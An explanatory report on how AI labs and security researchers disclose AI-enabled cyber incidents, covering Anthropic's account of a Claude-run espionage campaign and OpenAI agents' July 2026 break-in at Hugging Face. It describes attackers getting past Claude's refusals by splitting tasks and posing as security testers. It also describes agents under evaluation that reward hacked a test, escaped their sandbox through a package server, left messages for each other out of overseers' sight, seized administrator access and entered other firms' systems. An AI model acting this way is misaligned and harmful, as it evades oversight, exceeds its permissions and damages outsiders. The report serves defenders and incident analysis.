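# AI labs, security researchers and the disclosure of AI-enabled cyber incidents

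## What a security postmortem contains and how software flaws are disclosed

An AI-enabled cyber incident is a break-in, or an attempted one, in which an AI model did a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person directed it. Since November 2025, AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have published accounts of several such incidents. They have also announced flaws that their models found in widely used software and in cryptography. Security researchers have often judged these publications incomplete, late or promotional. The labs have answered that an investigation is still running, that a flaw has no fix yet, or that the missing details are proprietary.

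Both sides appeal to customs that predate AI. After a serious break-in, security people hope for a postmortem, which is a published account of what happened, why, whom it affected and what the company changed. When someone finds a flaw in another company's software, they expect coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

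### Investigating an intrusion

Investigations follow a fairly settled pattern, which NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, describes in detail. Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, largely from logs, which are computers' automatic records of logins, commands and connections. They identify the machines and accounts each event affected. They look for the weakness that let the intruder in and its underlying cause, such as a missing routine for replacing old passwords. They also preserve the evidence so that they can show where it came from and that it hasn't been altered. Judging the extent of the break-in is often the hardest part. Investigators who search only the machines they already suspect may underestimate it and leave the intruder active elsewhere.

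Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, published an unusually detailed postmortem on 1 February 2024. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by the Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, traces the break-in to October 2023, when an intruder got into Okta, a firm that manages logins for other companies, and stole a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

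At 09:22:49 on 14 November, an intruder began trying those credentials. Over the next nine days the intruder read 202 pages of Cloudflare's wiki, created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, installed a remote-control tool called Sliver and viewed 120 of its 11,904 code repositories. An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team shut down the first account 35 minutes later, and the last trace of the intruder was at 10:44 the next morning. Cloudflare could not confirm that 76 of the repositories had left its network, so it assumed they had.

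An outsider can judge a postmortem by whether it includes six things. The list is unofficial but draws on NIST's guidance, and Cloudflare's post includes all six.

1. A dated timeline, from the intruder's first action to the last, with the moment when the company noticed.
2. The cause, including the company's own mistakes. Cloudflare blamed its failure to replace the credentials and expressly cleared the makers of the software that the intruder used them on.
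3. Evidence that other defenders can use. Cloudflare listed two internet addresses, a domain name and the fingerprint of a malicious file.
4. Who was affected, and when they learned of it. Cloudflare reported that the intruder reached no customer data or customer systems.
5. An outside check. The security firm CrowdStrike made its own assessment and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.
6. Fixes, with dates. Between 27 November and 5 January much of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on a single clean-up project, replacing more than 5,000 credentials and examining 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion.

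The post appeared ten weeks after the alert, one day after CrowdStrike finished. That delay was tolerable because no customer had to do anything. Customers did have to act after thieves used a supplier's chatbot in August 2025 to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases, into which some customers had pasted passwords. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, and on 2 September it notified the customers and published a timeline and technical evidence (Cloudflare, 2025). The post mentions no commissioned outside check, but SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* (2025) quotes the security chief of another firm, AppOmni, who called it "an excellent example of transparency". The article also contrasts it with a briefer notice that Palo Alto Networks put out the same day. So a missing item may only mean that the company put speed first, provided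 that it fills the gap later.

Defenders will turn first to the third item, indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that other organisations can search for in their own systems. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks these traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change, an ordering known as the Pyramid of Pain. Hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom. A hash identifies a file exactly, but an attacker can get a new one by making a trivial change to the file. Internet addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace. Tactics, techniques and procedures, which describe how the attacker works, are at the top. Defenders need great effort to establish them, but an attacker can escape them only by working differently. Indicators at every level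 need context. An address, for example, is of little use to a defender without its role in the attack and the date it was last used. If an AI model writes new tools for each target, hashes will probably be even less useful than usual, and descriptions of the attacker's methods more useful.

Without an outside check, a company can leave an inaccurate account of an incident uncorrected. In 2023 Chinese state-backed hackers entered the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, as Fortune (2024) reported. That September Microsoft published an inaccurate statement on the likely root cause, and in November it acknowledged the error to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Microsoft did not update the public statement until 12 March 2024, when the board was concluding its review, according to the findings reproduced in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety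 Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). A government panel is a stronger check than CrowdStrike was for Cloudflare, because Cloudflare chose CrowdStrike itself and reported CrowdStrike's conclusions in its own post.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

With software flaws, publishing a description too early can help cause the break-ins it is meant to prevent. The US-government-funded CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University mediates between the parties involved. Its *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the finder of a flaw, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor that makes the software, the deployer that must install the fix, and the coordinator that helps them work together.

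When a finder reports a flaw to CERT/CC, CERT/CC checks the report and may decline to help, for example because the flaw is minor. If it accepts the case, it contacts the maker and plans an embargo, a period of silence that typically lasts 45 days from the first attempt at contact. The maker develops and tests a fix. Other companies may have built the same code into their own products, and where possible they get the fix privately before the public learns of the flaw. The flaw also needs a CVE identifier, its number in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Some makers are authorized to assign it themselves, and otherwise CERT/CC does. The maker and the finder see a draft of the announcement a week or two ahead. On the agreed date they publish it with instructions for obtaining the fix, and the CVE record goes into the catalogue. Until deployers install the fix, their machines remain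 open to attack by anyone who has read the announcement.

People have long disagreed about how much to publish about software flaws, and when. Before October 2000, CERT/CC did not disclose flaws that had no fix. It then said it would publish flaws after a deadline whether or not a fix existed, a change that Information Security News presented as a possible turning point in the debate. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, which are working code that shows how to use a flaw.

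One argument for publishing flaws is that it pressures makers to fix them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that without a responsible channel, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to force the maker to act. Publication can also encourage deployers to install fixes. CERT/CC warns that they are far less likely to make the effort if the maker ships a fix without mentioning the flaw. But a large company may struggle to produce a fix in 45 days, and announcing a flaw that nobody is yet exploiting may only help attackers.

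The appropriate delay before disclosure varies by case. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, gives makers 120 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC also publishes sooner when it has evidence of exploitation, and later when a fix requires a change to a technical standard. Any embargo can fail, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about when someone finds or uses it.

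CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises against partial disclosure ("Don't tease"). In CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who knows only that some feature of a product contains a flaw can often find it. A vague announcement may therefore help attackers without giving defenders a fix to install.

### AI agents and the tests that labs run on them

An agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps on its own to complete a task. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, adds that agents make decisions in response to changing conditions. A program gives the model a task, the model writes a command, the program runs the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. The model usually also produces a chain of thought, text in which it reasons before it acts. A log of commands shows investigators what an agent did,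 and the chain of thought may show why, though it can leave out things that influenced the model's choice.

Labs test how well their agents can attack computers so that they know the danger before releasing a model. In a common form of test, the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop its actions from reaching other systems. It attacks a deliberately vulnerable target and scores a point if it retrieves a hidden piece of text. Released models normally refuse many requests of this sort, and separate filters block others. Labs switch off some of these safeguards for the test because a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of ability, and because real attackers may find ways around the safeguards. With fewer safeguards, the lab relies mainly on the sandbox to keep a capable agent from attacking other people's computers.

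Reward hacking is when an AI agent gets a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend, such as by finding the answer file instead of breaking into the practice server. This makes the test result unreliable. If a cyber test's sandbox does not fully contain the agent, reward hacking can also affect outsiders, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

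### Why a lab's position is unusual

When criminals break into a company, the attacker and the victim are different parties, and the attacker rarely publishes a postmortem. When the attacker is an AI agent, a lab can be its operator. The Australian government faced this situation in 2026, when an OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, a government agency. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), followed. A lab can also be the victim, if someone else or one of its own agents breaks into its systems.

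The AI lab usually holds the only full record of the model's side of events. The target of an attack can log connections to its servers, but it cannot see the agent's instructions or chain of thought. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding an AI incident requires records of the agent's actions and of any changes to its task or permissions. They also point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, so a lab working from its own logs may miss part of the damage. Sharing those logs is also difficult because they may contain customers' private data. Legal reporting duties determine some of what a lab must tell the authorities, but the lab still has much discretion over what it tells the public.

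Labs also sell models for defensive work, so a lab's account of how dangerous AI attacks have become may advertise its own products even if it is accurate. Holding several roles is not improper in itself. CERT/CC has at various times been finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator, although not usually all at once. But a lab that ran the attacking agent, keeps the evidence, writes the account and sells the defence has more control than most companies over what others find out, so usable evidence and an outside check are especially important.

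The people who judge these accounts are loosely called the security community. They include staff who defend companies and governments, independent researchers who look for flaws, maintainers of open-source software (many of them volunteers), commercial security firms, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and specialists who test AI models. They have interests of their own. A defender in the middle of an attack wants indicators of compromise immediately, while a maintainer with an unfixed flaw may want everyone to stay quiet about it for another month.

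Some members of the community also work for the labs they assess. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports as the second most important measure for AI security. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations.

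## Anthropic's 2025 report on an AI-run espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Its 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes what the company believed was the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. The attackers were Anthropic's users, and the main evidence was the company's records of what they asked Claude to do.

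In August 2025, Anthropic had already published case studies of criminals who used Claude for fraud, extortion and break-ins, but people had closely directed those break-ins. In its November report, Anthropic made a much stronger claim, and security researchers wanted stronger evidence for it.

### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and labelled the group GTG-1002. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

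The attackers had written a program that ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An operator entered a target, and the program split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on their own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude used network scanners, password crackers and similar tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software.

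The report gives two examples of how people and software divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours on an intrusion. It scanned the target, found a flaw that would make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, and wrote code to exploit it. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack, and Claude then broke in and mapped the internal network. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database. It logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

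Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was unreliable at hacking. It "frequently overstated findings", presenting credentials that did not work as valid and public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude.

Anthropic itself made one error in its shorter summary post, which first gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a difference of perhaps a thousandfold. By then Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, had used the wrong number in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* to ask how the group had paid for so much computing and avoided detection.

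### What the 80 to 90 percent figure measures

Anthropic's best-known claim is that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. The company inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. People cannot sustain several requests a second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

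These observations are good evidence that a program was driving Claude, but calculating a percentage from them requires knowing what Anthropic counted, and Anthropic's descriptions differ. In the full report, the 80 to 90 percent is a share of tactical work, while people supplied 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the summary post, it is a share of the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress under oath on 17 December 2025 that he estimated the group automated 80 to 90 percent of the work "that previously required humans to do" (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

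The choice of what to count matters a good deal. A scan of a large network may involve thousands of operations, so it would weigh heavily in a count of them. It would add little to a count of work that once needed people, because hackers have used automatic scanners for decades. If the measure is clock time, the operator accounts for only about 4 or 5 percent of the total at the midpoints of the ranges in Anthropic's two worked examples.

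None of these measures seems to include building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop for *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He also said that Claude did not move from mapping a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the results. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. That estimate is probably more useful to a defender than the percentage, although outsiders can't check either.

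The caveats were not widely repeated. At the December hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said the attack had shown that complex campaigns could run "with little to no human interaction", although Anthropic had described a person approving each major step.

### The criticisms

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", CyberScoop reported. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to the technology news site The Stack. Another specialist, djnn, said that Anthropic's report had none of the details a threat report normally contains, such as domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and a list of their techniques.

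Other critics doubted the autonomy claim or said that nobody could test it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that readers still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output was. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do "what nobody else can do", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

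Beaumont objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic itself had said that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, though The Stack noted that the company did not name any of them.

Some critics attacked Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the affair "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who was alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would drive out open models. LeCun wasn't a neutral judge, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models. But Anthropic does end the report by arguing for the use of Claude in defence and noting that its own investigators used Claude extensively in this case.

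The attribution to China also drew objections. Bell noted that Anthropic claimed "high confidence" without describing its method. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese state hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also thought the choice odd, because Anthropic was likely to notice the activity. She suggested that the group may have wanted Washington to see it.

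### What a defender could not do

Suppose a security manager at a chemical manufacturer reads the report on the day it comes out. Her company is in one of the targeted industries, and she wants to know whether GTG-1002 got into its systems.

With a list of the addresses the attackers connected from, and the dates, she could search her firewall's records for September and have an answer the same afternoon. Anthropic mentions that the attackers' code confirmed a successful exploit by calling back to a server they controlled. With that server's name, she could check whether any of her machines had contacted it. If Anthropic had described the hidden accounts Claude created, she could look for similar ones. If it had named the software with the flaw, she could at least find out whether her company ran it.

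The published report describes only general behaviour for defenders to look for, such as scanning, password testing and unusual database queries. A large company sees some of this every day from criminals, researchers and its own testers, so its defenders can't tell which activity came from GTG-1002, the group behind the campaign. A search that finds nothing would do little to rule out a break-in. Anthropic had evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, so a company that missed the first break-in might still have had an intruder when the report came out in November.

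### Anthropic's replies

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic did share indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. The indicators were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", he said. Anthropic had also contacted affected organisations directly. A private warning is better than a public list for a victim Anthropic had identified, because it arrives sooner and doesn't reveal to the attackers what investigators know.

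But private sharing misses organisations without an agreement, like the chemical manufacturer above, and victims whom Anthropic could not see because the attackers reached them with a different model or no model at all. According to Axios, Graham told Congress in December that companies would need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for news of AI threats, which suggests that the existing channels weren't good enough. Klein gave CyberScoop no reason for keeping the indicators from the public. There may have been a good one, such as a request from an intelligence agency, but Anthropic could have said so without revealing anything sensitive.

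Bell's defence, written less than 24 hours after publication, was that confirmation takes time. He pointed out that victims might need to finish their own investigations, that governments coordinate carefully before they blame another state, and that researchers need evidence before they can validate anything. This fairly explains the lack of outside confirmation in November 2025, but it doesn't explain the missing indicators, because by Klein's account Anthropic already had them, and two months had passed since it detected the campaign.

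Indicators can be useful even against an attacker who relies on common tools, because the attacker still has to connect from somewhere, send stolen data somewhere and create accounts with particular names. File fingerprints are of little use here, since legitimate testers run the same popular network scanners all the time. Beaumont's remark that detections for these techniques already exist lends some support to the broader argument that indicators are of little use against such an attacker.

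Governments publish such details even about attackers who use ordinary methods. FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) concerns a different set of hackers, who ran automated scanners, guessed passwords and exploited software flaws, some of them more than ten years old. The agencies released a downloadable file of indicators and named the Chinese company that they say enabled the hackers. So the complaint about indicators still holds after all three replies.

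Klein gave CyberScoop more evidence for the attribution than the report had. He cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and said the targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not share. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. The office hours are weak evidence, since they fit any employer in the same time zone. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders would need the withheld indicators to test it.

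The Stack compared Anthropic with the security firm Volexity, which had published a report in October 2025 on another group that The Stack describes as China-linked. Volexity included indicators and techniques, and judged with high confidence that the group used language models, though it acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. It had to infer this from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the campaign's tempo, whereas Anthropic could observe the AI directly but saw less of what happened on the victims' networks. If labs published indicators, firms like Volexity could match the labs' evidence with their own.

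### Later evidence on autonomous attacks

More detail on GTG-1002 came out almost seven months later. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors whom Anthropic rated a medium risk. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a standard system for security testers. The paper names three of the group's techniques, all ordinary: remote login, exploiting network services and packing up stolen data.

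The group stood out, they argue, because an AI agent linked these steps together and decided what to do next. So Beaumont was right about the tools, but this doesn't count against Anthropic's central claim, which was about who operated them. They add that MITRE's catalogue has no entry for that kind of orchestration. Even a perfect list of GTG-1002's techniques would therefore omit the part that Anthropic considered new.

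GTG-1002 was also unusual because most of the banned users wanted help with preparation, especially writing malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. But Anthropic devised the risk score itself and chose accounts it knew enough about to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

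Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, described further cases. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist's success rate was therefore at least a third, compared with Bell's figure of 10 to 17 percent for GTG-1002.

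Tentler's doubt about what attackers could get from AI models therefore now looks mistaken. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents even broke into Hugging Face without any person directing them. But these later attacks can't confirm what percentage of the work AI did in the earlier GTG-1002 campaign, and most of Easterly's questions about that campaign remain unanswered. The later cases also show that how autonomously an AI acts is a poor guide to how much harm an attack does. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

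They also weaken the Grugq's objection to the attribution. Anthropic linked one of the 2026 groups to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If Russian spies are willing to use an American model, it is less surprising that Chinese ones would.

### How the September 2026 report differs

The September 2026 report is much longer and covers seven kinds of misuse, from hacking to influence campaigns and weapons development. The hacking section alone fills 37 pages, according to the report's table of contents. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists more than 30 group labels from the report but omits at least two. Many of the groups are not hackers.

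| | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | None | Lists for most of the hacking cases, including internet addresses and domains |
| Tools and techniques | Stages of the attack and types of tool, with no tools named | Named malware and specific methods |
| Confidence in attribution | "High confidence", with no method given | Words such as "suspected" and "likely", with more of the evidence |
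| Degree of autonomy | 80 to 90 percent | A description of which decisions people made |
| Outside evidence cited | None | Public reporting by Microsoft and others on some of the groups |

Anthropic named seven malicious programs belonging to a Russia-linked group and explained how the group took over the Wi-Fi systems of hotel suppliers to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July, so readers could compare the two accounts.

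Outside firms could also check their own records. ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis, said it had classified the group's malware weeks before Anthropic's report. It had received five versions of one program in 25 days, each with a different fingerprint. This fits Anthropic's account of AI agents rebuilding malware whenever a security product detects it, although ReversingLabs said it could not tell from its data whether AI had produced the five versions. If attackers can do this routinely, labs will need to release fingerprints sooner.

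In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) wrote that security experts largely applauded the September report, and singled out its indicators as something that similar reporting from OpenAI lacked. This counts against the "marketing stunt" theory, since Anthropic went on to publish material that helps defenders whether or not they buy Claude. It also weakens Klein's 2025 defence, because the company evidently has no general objection to publishing indicators.

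Martin noted that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't tell how common such attacks are. It also now attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected state-sponsored" group, though it earlier named China and claimed high confidence. It is unclear whether Anthropic has become less sure or is just wording the claim loosely.

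A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic did not name the product, which is normal while a flaw has no fix. But it also did not say in its account of the case whether it had told the maker, which the product's customers would want to know.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works at Google, wrote that the public knew of these attacks only because Anthropic had investigated them, but that some of the press would still present them simply as harm done with Claude. He warned that "if we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop."

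## Two companies' accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders had little to compare with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. They had more after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because both companies investigated and published their findings. Hugging Face described the attack first, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Over the next five weeks it added to its account several times and changed parts of it.

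### From the first warnings to the admission

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest chronology, with exact times in UTC. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which have no direct connection to the internet. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that fetches and stores software packages. Many agents shared one Artifactory login.

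On 8 May a training task required some Google Drive files that the agent could not open. The agent tried to get Artifactory to fetch them, which failed but left a file on the Artifactory server. Four days later an agent missing a different file left a note there on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. At about the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and saw that agents were online when they should not have been.

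On 26 June agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but advised that the test could continue. It continued until the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out late on 4 July.

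On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took the server offline, brought up a rebuilt one, and on 6 July told JFrog about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see its importance, although other staff had noticed it in May and again on 27 June.

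At 00:06 on 8 July agents got back on the internet through the rebuilt server. On 9 July they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and on 10 July they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. At 04:38 on 11 July a booby-trapped dataset made one of the company's servers return its own passwords, and by 16:07 agents could run commands there. They went from that foothold to administrator-level access on several clusters, which are groups of servers that run as one system, in less than 13 hours.

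The agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

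OpenAI found out about the break-in indirectly, after its monitoring tool flagged odd activity on its own network at 12:03 on 19 July. Later that day, agents on the network gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the account where the agents kept their files. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

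The 19 July alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's systems that, by OpenAI's account, played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without those attacks, the company might have taken much longer to make the connection. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July contained no indicators of compromise. Including the Artifactory address or the storage account would have given OpenAI something to search for three days before its own alert, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face had found either by then.

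### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after it shut the agents out. The notice attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had told the police and recommended that users replace their access tokens. It was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data.

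According to the notice, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI had reduced the attacking agents' refusals for the test, so they did not face the same restrictions. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for defenders.

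In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". The company called its findings preliminary. It said the agents had been trying to cheat on ExploitGym and had used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to get online.

Hugging Face published far more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). While trying to stop the attack, its staff had retrieved some of the agents' logs from the base on Modal. They matched these against Hugging Face's records and recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, which is unusually good evidence for a victim to have. Most of the actions failed.

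The timeline also supported OpenAI's account of the agents' aim. The agents had reached deep into Hugging Face's systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud, it used a setting that only simulates the result. That fits an agent looking for answers better than one trying to do damage.

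Hugging Face then corrected its account. The first version, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian), described the contents of the five datasets as challenge solutions. In the later version, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to challenges and solutions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists two more corrections: the campaign lasted about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face, and ExploitGym's maintainers had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. A public edit history records what Hugging Face changed and when.

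Dubach also warns against treating the five datasets as the full extent of the break-in. Hugging Face reported that the agents got into an internal database and opened a stored secret containing 136 keys. Its controls blocked 84 other attempts to access its stores of credentials and keys. The company found no alterations in the software it had released to users, but the agents had the ability to alter some of that software.

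On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement. It named Artifactory as the software with the flaw and described the "pre-release model" as a research prototype that it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that during the Hugging Face incident the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other tests had entered a few more. In a shorter update the next day, OpenAI named CrowdStrike and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, as the outside advisers.

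OpenAI disclosed the spring's events on 5 August, in a talk added late to the programme at Black Hat, a large security conference. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) turns the video of the talk into a chronology that covers the impossible task of 8 May, the message board, the July outage and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's cloud. He also notes that on 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model that could read the messages earlier agents had left.

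Willison's chronology omits both the staff noticing the board in late May and the alert of 27 June. OpenAI described both in the report of 26 August, and they led the news coverage. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI was milder, conceding that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

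### Statements that the August report changed

OpenAI dated its July updates and left the original announcement beneath them. It did not do the same for the August report, so readers must compare the texts to find the changes.

The July and August accounts differ on how the agents got online. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had gained privileges and moved across its research network until they reached a machine with internet access. In the August version, Artifactory, the package server that every agent could use, passed their requests to the internet. The agents spread through OpenAI's network mainly on 19 July, according to that version, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI may have mistakenly combined two episodes in the first 48 hours. The difference matters to other companies that run similar tests, because one that believed the July version would guard its internet-connected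 machines and might overlook its package server.

The research prototype carried out most of the break-in, but OpenAI now also described what its commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. OpenAI ran these agents without the safeguards in the customer version. Even so, its July wording, "a combination of OpenAI models", had not indicated how much the commercial model contributed.

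On 19 July, agents running a third model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory again. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's planned next release. OpenAI had said that Astra was not involved, and said on 28 July that no model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. Both statements were narrower than they sounded but remain accurate, since the third model was a separate version and acted only against OpenAI.

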